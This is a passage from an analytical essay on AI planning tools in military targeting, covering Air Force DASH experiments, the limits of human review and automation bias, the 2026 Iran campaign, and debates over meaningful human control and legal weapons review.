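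Critics reply that the cut came just as testing was becoming harder. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) had named a trained workforce as one of four things the Pentagon needed for better testing, alongside digital engineering, modern infrastructure and improved oversight. Schmidt and Guertin argue that the automated tools meant to make up for lost staff are still close to prototypes. If the Pentagon replaces experienced testers too soon, it could lose their judgement before it has a validated substitute.

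The two men used to run the office, and Schmidt approved both of the 2024 manuals, so they may not be impartial. But they support the tools that the Pentagon wants to use and ask for more investment in them, so they mainly object to the order in which things are happening.

### Can simulation replace the testers?

Simulation can replace some of the testers' work. They can run thousands of virtual flights overnight instead of watching dozens of similar real ones, and study the unusual results that software picks out. A smaller team could then cover more conditions than a larger one does now.

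The claim is much weaker when applied to deciding what to simulate. To expose the Patriot's clock fault in simulation, for example, someone would first have had to think of varying how long the system had been running. Software can search combinations of the conditions it is given, but it is less likely to detect that an important condition is missing. A team under pressure to finish has little reason to look for one.

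More simulation also gives testers more to check. Suppose a programme uses a simulation to cut its live test flights from 60 to 20, but needs 15 extra flights to validate the simulation. It still saves 25 flights, but it needs people who can judge whether the 15 were enough and covered the right conditions. The Joint Simulation Environment took years of that kind of expert work. Even as director, Guertin said that digital twins would "aid, but not obviate" live tests, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

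Companies may find the faults themselves if enough of their own money is at stake. In the Hoover Institution's *The Pentagon Needs Cheaper Mistakes*, Vivek Lall argues that the contractor on an Army missile interceptor project has a strong incentive to discover flawed assumptions early because it is paying $423 million of an estimated $1.08 billion. That is plausible during design. Once the company has a product to sell, though, it has less reason than an outside tester to publicize a flaw, since doing so might lose it the contract.

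Cutting DOT&E leaves the services' own independent test agencies in place to carry out operational tests and accredit simulations, but it reduces the capacity to question their work from outside the service that wants the weapon. That capacity includes staff who can reanalyse a simulation's validation report and notice, for instance, that all the flights took place in light wind.

It is too early to measure the effect of the cut. A fair test would compare the faults found in service before and after it, for systems of similar difficulty, and Schmidt and Guertin offer no such comparison. Independent testers also cannot make anyone act on their findings. Similarly, the Patriot's identification system was not fixed before 2003, despite poor results in exercises.

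## How reliable are the plans, and can a person find the bad ones?

After testers have checked a weapon and its simulator, the last safeguard is a person who examines the plans before anyone carries one out. Some of the best public evidence on the quality of machine-made plans comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and military programmers get about two weeks to write planning software, and military crews try it in simulated battles.

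### The same error rate, many more plans

The first round, in April 2025, tested software that suggests actions a crew could take in response to something on the map, such as striking a target or refueling an aircraft. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a reprint of the official release, reports that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions.

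The crews did the unaided run first, so they had more practice by the time they got the tools, and that practice may account for some of the improvement. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

The colonel in charge said the software's errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Officials made the same claim about the second round, DASH-2, in July 2025. In that round, six companies and one military team wrote software to find the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

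Two officers gave different speed figures for DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that software made 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while staff made 3 in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came 16 times faster. The officers may have been comparing different things, such as the software alone and a crew using it.

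Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Many of these solutions probably only paired weapons with targets, which is less than a full engagement plan.

Henley reports that the software generated 30 times as many options as people did, so even at the same error rate, it would leave 30 times as many bad options to find. If a tenth of all options were bad, a crew that wrote 60 would produce 6 bad ones, while the software would generate 1,800 options, 180 of them bad.

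The errors may also be of different kinds. Claude said that the software's plans weren't all viable and that the faults were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day, when cloud can hide the target from the sensor. The weapon may still be available, in range and suited to the target, so a reviewer has to connect the type of sensor with the weather to see the problem.

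Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which was too short to build in every check. A single fix would have raised the share of valid recommendations from one company's software from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The crews used the version without that fix, so nearly a third of the recommendations it gave them were invalid. If that company was typical, "on par" would mean that people did about as badly.

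### 97 percent against 48 percent

The third round, DASH-3, took place in September 2025 with US, Canadian and British crews. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The Air Force reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its courses of action met the same standard.

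Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their usual training. Most crew members were used to air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of background to learn, one hour to solve the problems, and unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Some forgot or misremembered the background under pressure.

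The material was also new to the software, but the company whose tool scored 97 percent had converted every spreadsheet in the briefing package and rewritten the narrative parts for it. A headquarters in a war would receive much messier information. The people who scored 48 percent were under stress and doing unfamiliar work, so experienced planners doing their normal jobs would probably score higher.

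The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. Scores for the other tools are not public, and a contest winner tends to be partly lucky, for the same reason that a top-ranked plan tends to be overrated. The Air Force did not publish how many plans it judged. If 32 of 33 plans passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. With 970 passes out of 1,000, that lower limit would be about 96 percent.

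The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the judges, gives their criteria for "viable", or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who knows may be stricter or more lenient, and a fluent, complete document can look more valid than a hurried one. A stronger test would put all the plans in a common format, mix them, and have at least two specialists score each one without knowing whether a person or software wrote it.

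DASH-3 also left much of the weather problem untested because its simulation did not fully include weather. Organizers instead introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. The figure also does not measure how often plans would succeed, because a viable plan can still fail half the time against a real enemy.

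None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One American lieutenant described some of the software's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. If crews rework the plans in this way, the relevant figure is the quality of the reworked plans, which the Air Force has not published.

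### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first suggested actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third added the supporting forces. Errors compound across linked tools, as they do across the links of an engagement plan. If the errors are independent, three steps that are each right 97 percent of the time produce good plans 91 percent of the time. If each step is right only 70 percent of the time, that falls to 34 percent.

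Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that military crews acted as expert evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement helps improve software quickly, but it is a poor way to get an independent score because the evaluators were helping to shape what they judged. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way, though early trends showed faster decisions.

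*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, a U.S. Air Force article by Henley, describes a later DASH round, which a dated photograph places in July. The organizers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and set problems that had no perfect answer. This is more realistic, but it makes a score like 97 percent harder to interpret, since two competent judges could disagree about whether a plan is valid. The Air Force's announcements of the May and July rounds contain no accuracy or viability figures to compare with the DASH-3 percentages.

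### A hundred hours of reading

At one minute each, 6,000 plans would take one person 100 hours to read. Keeping up with software that produces them in an hour would take 100 reviewers, and a minute is too short to check a plan's route against a map, its weapon against the weather, and its target against recent intelligence.

In practice, a crew would read only the top of each list. Reading five plans for each of 20 problems would take 100 minutes at one minute per plan. But the ranking software would have rejected more than 98 percent of the plans before a person saw any.

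A reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the time available. Suppose a reviewer has time to examine 1,000 plans, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. These two rates are invented, because the Air Force has not published how many bad plans its crews caught. The share of good plans in the table is either 97 percent, the figure for the best tool in DASH-3, or 70 percent, the figure for the company in DASH-2 whose software needed a fix.

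| | 97% of plans are good | 70% of plans are good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans before review | 30 | 300 |
| Bad plans accepted | 6 | 60 |
| Good plans accepted | 873 | 630 |
| Good plans rejected | 97 | 70 |
| Share of accepted plans that are bad | 0.7% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the share of bad plans among those accepted is about 13 times higher with the worse software. If a commander carries out 20 of the accepted plans, picked at random, the chance that at least one is bad is about 13 percent with the better software and 84 percent with the worse.

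With the better software, 97 of the 121 plans that the reviewer rejects are good, so about four out of five objections are mistaken. A reviewer who keeps learning that the rejected plans were good may start to object less often, even to bad plans.

The calculation also treats all bad plans as equally easy to catch. Suppose 200 of the 300 bad plans have obvious faults, such as a drone that would run out of fuel, and 100 have subtle ones, such as the infrared sensor problem. If the reviewer catches 95 percent of the obvious faults and half of the subtle ones, the overall catch rate is still 80 percent, but 50 of the 60 bad plans that get through have subtle faults.

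Now suppose the developers fix all the obvious faults, so that 90 percent of the plans are good. Only subtle faults remain, and the reviewer catches just half of the bad plans, so about 6 percent of the accepted plans are bad. If the reviewer still caught 80 percent of the bad plans, the figure would be about 2 percent. The human check has become less effective because the remaining faults are harder to spot, though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

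People miss subtle errors more than other kinds because they usually check a plan for things that look out of place. A fuel shortage may show up as a red number, but the infrared error consists of two ordinary facts on different screens, and the reviewer has to know that they conflict. Catching it may take more expertise than writing an acceptable plan from familiar parts.

Rarity also makes errors harder to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading plans is a different task, but a reviewer who sees few bad plans could plausibly become less watchful too. If the catch rate fell from 80 to 50 percent with the better software, about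 1.7 percent of the accepted plans would be bad instead of 0.7 percent.

### What a person can check in minutes

A person can check some parts of a plan quickly, but others depend on work that someone had to finish long before the plan appeared.

| Part | What a reviewer can check in minutes | What needs checking beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether positions, weather and targets match the latest reports | Whether the databases behind them are accurate |
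| Rules | Whether someone has entered today's limits | Whether the software applies every limit correctly |
| Feasibility | Whether timing, fuel and weapons fit together | Whether the performance figures are right |
| Ranking | Whether the order changes when the weights do | Whether the weights suit this kind of mission |
| Simulator's forecast | Whether the situation resembles ones that testers covered | Whether simulated success rates match real ones |
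| Plans never shown | Why the software dropped a few of the best discarded plans | Whether it tends to miss whole types of plan |

The inputs are often the best place to start looking for bad plans, but a reviewer has to compare them with a source other than the planning software, because the software's data will match its inputs even when those inputs are wrong.

Checking rules and feasibility mostly requires knowing what to look for. Once someone has noticed the infrared problem, a programmer can write a rule that compares every weapon's sensor with the forecast, and the computer can apply it to 6,000 plans. People then have to look for faults that no rule covers yet, which is slower and takes more knowledge.

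The DASH crews often lacked that knowledge outside their own specialty. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also said the software led him to consider a satellite where he would normally have thought of an aircraft. This wider choice is one of the software's benefits, but an air specialist who would not have thought of a satellite may not notice when the software picks one that cannot see the target. A team with a specialist for each type of system could find more of these errors, but it would need more people and time.

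The 48 percent result also makes it unclear whether people can judge the software's plans under pressure, since about half of the plans they write under the same pressure are invalid. Recognizing a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one. DASH could have measured this by asking crews to sort good plans from bad, but the published results compare only the plans that people and software produced.

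The simulator's forecast is the hardest part of a plan to check during an operation, because the plan doesn't show the simulator's errors. A short record of the conditions in which the simulator has matched real flights would help the reviewer most.

A reviewer cannot directly examine plans that the software never generated, but can partly compensate by sketching a plan before looking at the list. If nothing like it appears, the reviewer can ask whether the software rejected it or never considered it. A crew in battle may not have time for this, since the DASH-3 crews took about 19 minutes to write their own plans.

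### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Researchers usually measure it by giving people an aid that is right most of the time, making it fail, and seeing whether they notice.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people make targeting decisions with different kinds of computer help. Correct advice made them faster, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate. When the aid was usually reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy more if the computer recommended decisions than if it only organized the information. This counts against showing a reviewer only a ranked list of plans, though the sample was small.

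In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to alert students to events, they responded correctly to about 59 percent of them, compared with about 97 percent for students without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

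Wrong computer advice also misleads trained professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of mostly medical decision aids. In the studies they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The effect was smaller than in the student experiment, perhaps because clinicians know their subject and have more to lose.

Some experience with AI can also increase automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most experience. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more before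 they know enough to catch its errors.

None of these experiments asked people to choose among ranked engagement plans, so their percentages can't supply the missing values in the review calculation. But they make it unsafe to assume that a reviewer's catch rate stays the same once the software starts making recommendations. During DASH-3, crews' trust in the software rose as they used it. That trust was reasonable if the tools were good, but the Air Force has not shown whether crews still caught the bad plans as their trust grew. It collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH-2, so it may already know part of the answer.

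### Do explanations and warnings help?

Explanations are the most popular aid. Many of the DASH-2 tools gave reasons for their rankings, which DefenseScoop reports made the battle managers more confident. Confidence helps only if it rises for good plans and falls for bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The software could truthfully explain that it chose the infrared weapon for its range and availability, which would reassure a reader without prompting them to consider whether clouds would block its sensor. Listing the conditions under which a plan would fail would be more useful than listing its merits.

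In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied 199 people, some of whom had to make their own decision or wait before they could see an AI's suggestion. These measures, meant to make people think first, reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A programme that chooses its display by asking crews what they prefer may therefore end up with a less effective one.

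Uncertainty displays have shown promise among pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 flight instructors dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft with advice from a decision aid. Half of them also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence level. Those who saw it stalled the aircraft less often and more readily reversed a wrong response.

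The benefit depends on whether the confidence figure falls when the aid is more likely to be wrong. A margin of error based only on the number of simulated runs will not track that likelihood, and a narrow margin may encourage a reviewer to accept a bad plan. Showing the plan's score against several different simulated opponents would be cruder but would better reflect the uncertainty about the real opponent.

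Another aid is an explanation that contrasts the recommended option with the one the person would probably have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own later more than ordinary explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

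A planning display could put the top plan next to the best one that uses a different kind of weapon and mark where they differ. If only the second plan uses a radar-guided weapon, the reviewer has a reason to ask which sensor suits the current weather. The comparison won't reveal an error that both plans share, such as a wrong target position.

Planted errors can train reviewers and test how well they catch mistakes. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough to rule out mistakes.

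In an exercise, organizers could hide 20 plans with known faults among 1,000 and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer catches 14, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. Over several exercises, the interval would narrow enough to compare displays and crews. The planted faults would need to be as subtle as the ones the software makes, and even then they could only resemble errors that somebody already knew about. Planting faulty plans in a real operation would also require a reliable way to stop anyone from carrying out one that the reviewer missed.

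### Human checking in the Iran campaign

AI was used in targeting during the 2026 US campaign against Iran, though the public record covers the selection of targets more than the ranking of engagement plans. The military confirmed early on that it was using AI to sort data. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in a March video that the tools sifted "vast amounts of data in seconds".

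Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is an average of one target about every three minutes.

That average is not a measure of how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have examined some targets months earlier. The number of reviewers is not public. If 50 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for the four days, they would have had over an hour of working time per target, while five reviewers would have had about seven minutes.

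Other claims rest on weaker evidence. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026) cites several unnamed people familiar with US operations, who said that tools including Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision from a list that software has drawn up.

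In February a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Iranian state media, it killed at least 168 children. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. The forces had been attacking a neighbouring base, which had once included the school building.

It isn't known whether AI had any part in choosing the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting software, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. Old records can mislead people whether or not they use AI. If they caused this mistake, a reviewer who checked the target against the same records would have found a match, and would have needed recent images or another independent source to discover the error.

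Former commanders see a strong case for the technology. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had collected far more information than their analysts could process. Unread information can include signs that civilians are present, so software that processes it could prevent some errors, though it could also cause others. The benefit depends on whether staff spend the time they save on checking more carefully or on pursuing more targets.

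On September 16, 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard testimony on these questions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the subject as military AI in general, so the hearing was not an investigation of the Iran strikes. In Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, argued that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. The experiments on automation bias make her concern plausible, but the article gives no count of how often reviewers in a real campaign accepted bad recommendations.

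Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can greatly change its output. A planning staff could test for this by moving a target's estimated position by a few metres, and should examine the recommendation more closely if the plan changes. Chapa also wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

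The Pentagon may find it hard to learn from the errors that get through. Military Times reports that an inspector general's review, released in May, found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protections for civilians.

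## Does choosing from a machine's options amount to human control?

Suppose planning software generates 300 plans for an attack on a bridge, discards 295 and shows a commander the other five. She makes the final decision without being pushed towards any plan, but the software has chosen her options. Governments, lawyers and military researchers disagree about whether she controls the attack.

A commander's control over an attack depends on what she knows, how much time she has, whether she can refuse, and whether she can influence what the software offers. Suppose the software gives her five plans for striking a bridge, all at noon because cameras work better in daylight, when a market beside the bridge is full. If nobody tells her about the market, she cannot choose well. If she knows about it but has two minutes, she may not work out which plan endangers it least. If her superior expects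 her to approve one of the five, she has little power to refuse. Even with knowledge, time and authority, she cannot choose a night attack unless she can ask the software for one or her staff can write one.

All of these come in degrees. Much of the dispute is about how much of each a commander needs, and at what stage.

### Final approval by a responsible person

On the simplest view, the operator has control because she approved the plan. A Pentagon official took roughly this position in a statement to Bloomberg, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

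The best argument that choosing from a machine's options amounts to human control is that commanders have long chosen from options prepared by other people. A staff may consider dozens of approaches and present three, and few people would say that the commander has lost control. Because she is responsible for the choice, she has a reason to ask hard questions, and everyone else knows who must answer for it. She could not command if she had to trace the origin of every option herself.

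Annett and Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, object in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of a specific strike comes far too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and prioritized targets in ways that leave the person few real choices. For example, if software moved the drones east of a bridge an hour ago, they may no longer be able to approach from the west.

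Defenders of final approval can point out that human staffs also narrow the choices, and that a commander who dislikes all five plans can send them back. This is fair if she has time and her staff can still plan without the software. But a staff officer can also explain why the night attack was dropped, may know about the market from experience, and can be disciplined for leaving it out. Software can't be disciplined, and it can show why a plan was dropped only if its designers made it record the discarded plans.

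### Extending meaningful human control to advice

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that a person's presence at the final step is not enough for "meaningful human control". The standard began with autonomous weapons, and they want to extend it to decision-support systems, which only advise.

They argue that people in charge of force must catch the system's failures, answer for the results and act as moral agents. An approval does little to catch failures if the person has no realistic chance of noticing an error. They therefore propose that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, form a considered judgement of its advice, evaluate the likely real effects, and filter out what they don't accept. Evaluating the effects is the hardest of these for simulated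 plans.

Their main example is Israeli targeting in Gaza, as described by unnamed sources in reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call. One source said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said staff spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the target was male. Staff also felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

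Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, because superiors created the pressure. Headquarters can also relieve it. An army would need about 13 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to spend an hour on each of 100 targets a day.

The power to refuse can also be weaker than it looks. Amoroso and colleagues point out that operators who wrongly override the software take the blame personally, but can blame the software if they accept bad advice.

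They conclude that the reported practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. They add that the reported error rate of about 10 percent made strikes on impermissible targets virtually certain. If the reports are accurate, the charge about precautions is strong. The argument about certainty is weaker, because it applies to almost any large campaign. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, a thousand strikes would include about ten errors, whether people or software chose the targets. The more useful legal question is whether staff could feasibly have checked more.

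The strongest objection to the extended standard is that a commander who deliberates for an hour against an enemy who plans in seconds may lose her own forces and the civilians they protect. Amoroso and colleagues accept that this pressure is real but argue that the law already requires armed forces to resist it. They also doubt that AI always saves time. A nuclear missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. If software detects a launch four minutes sooner but officers need five more minutes to rule out a false alarm, leaders have one minute less to decide.

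This reply works well for planned strikes on bridges and buildings, where headquarters usually sets the deadline, but less well for a ship under missile attack, where the enemy sets it.

To put the standard into practice, Amoroso and colleagues recommend software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as how to operate the system. They would prefer a treaty, but consider national doctrine and military manuals the next best option.

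### Building the commander's intent into the software

Annett and Giordano want people to exert control much earlier. Under their proposal, called Synthesized Command and Control, the software takes in the commander's intent, acceptable risks and rules of engagement as constraints and weights that shape everything it does. In the bridge example, the commander's staff might ban strikes near the market during opening hours. The software would then apply the ban to all 300 plans, and a night attack would probably be on the list.

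One proposal describes a commander's control over the system in terms borrowed from signal processing. A function A(f) represents the system's behaviour at different frequencies. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each part, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. A commander might, for example, keep the purpose at full strength while damping sudden changes of route over a town.

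Annett and Giordano's approach is so far closer to an analogy than an engineering method. They do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, and they report no experiment. They also define S(f) as the system's behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the figure caption.

A more basic objection is that nobody can write down in advance everything a commander cares about. A rule about the market does not protect refugees who take shelter under the bridge that morning. Annett and Giordano answer that the controls should adjust to context, and they are exploring fuzzy logic, in which a rule can apply partly instead of fully or not at all. Fuzzy logic could make existing rules more flexible, but it would not add a rule that nobody thought of.

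A stronger defence is that a commander approving a plan at the last minute may not know about the refugees either. Engineers can at least test a written rule against thousands of situations beforehand. Militaries could also combine the two, setting limits early and having a person check the latest reports before the attack.

The approach also depends on who sets the weights. Tripling the weight on harm to bystanders can change which plan ranks first, as it did with the three invented plans earlier. If a contractor chose that weight two years ago, the software may be ranking plans by the contractor's priorities, even though they are labeled as the commander's intent.

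### Prohibiting some uses

Others argue that for some weapons no check before the attack could be good enough. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and on those designed or used to target people.

Timing is part of the argument, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection within seconds, possibly after the commander has approved the plan. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law.

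It would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon, so a person who approves it as a target at noon cannot know who will be on board when a drone finds it at three, however carefully she reads the plan. A tank is much less likely to switch to civilian use.

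Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to them and that they could bring significant humanitarian advantages, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, banning it would lead to more deaths.

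The ICRC also warns that the weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, so its case doesn't depend only on how well a careful army would use them. Supporters of a ban can add that a claim of lower civilian harm needs evidence from realistic conditions, and that simulations are weakest at representing how people behave in war. I find this more persuasive for weapons that target people than for those that target warships at sea, where there are fewer civilians to mistake for a target.

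However, the ICRC's proposals apply to weapons that select targets after activation, so they would not settle the original case. If the commander approves a strike on that particular bridge, she has selected the target, and the proposed ban would not cover the plan even if she had only 20 seconds to read it.

### What national policies require

US policy uses a flexible standard. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by First Amendment Watch. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require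 manual control.

The standard sets no minimum time for reading a plan and no rule about how options reach the commander. Choosing one of five plans could satisfy it, and so could activating a weapon that later selects its own targets. Annett and Giordano complain that the directive gives no doctrine for how people should be involved.

After the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

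The Pentagon's targeting doctrine also changed in April 2026. NDTV reports that a new chapter describes possible future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and a possible need for completely autonomous systems because of the speed of war. This doesn't contradict the official's statement, which was about present practice. But monitoring would be weaker control than approval, because an attack goes ahead if the monitor does nothing.

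Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the policy could allow something like Annett and Giordano's approach. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the American standard, both documents leave armed forces to decide what is appropriate.

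### Can a legal review cover plans that do not exist yet?

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

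States conduct these reviews around the time they buy a weapon, according to an event note by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI on a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Planning software may generate the plan for a particular attack years later. That isn't automatically a problem, because lawyers who review a rifle assess its expected uses rather than every future shot, and the soldier remains responsible for each shot. But if software also decides the route, the weapon and the timing, the reviewers have to predict much more of how the armed forces will use the system.

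A review based on simulation could reasonably cover a class of future plans. Suppose lawyers approve attacks on fixed radar sites at least a kilometre from any home, in winds up to 8 metres per second, because testers have checked the simulation against flights under those conditions. The software could then reject any plan outside those limits. A plan for a day with winds of 12 metres per second would need more testing and probably another review, even if it scored 95 percent.

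Checking a random sample of plans gives only limited assurance that the rest are lawful. If lawyers examine 299 randomly chosen plans and find none unlawful, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of such plans are lawful. But if software produces 6,000 plans in an hour, as two tools did in the DASH experiments, 60 of them could still be unlawful. The estimate also may not hold for the highest-ranked plans, which are not a random sample. If an unlawful shortcut raises a plan's score, the search will tend to rank that plan near the top.

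Software updates add to the difficulty. Under a US memorandum signed on September 28, 2026, which covers only counter-drone systems, legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule avoids wasted work, but somebody has to recognize which changes are material. Planning software retrained to save fuel might start sending drones over a village, even though nobody changed the drones or their warheads.

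It is also not certain that Article 36 applies to planning software, because the protocol does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that treats the software as an office tool might review only the drone. Reviewers also cannot decide in advance whether expected civilian harm is excessive in a particular attack, because that depends on who is near the target and what the attack would achieve that day.

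### The Geneva text and the November conference

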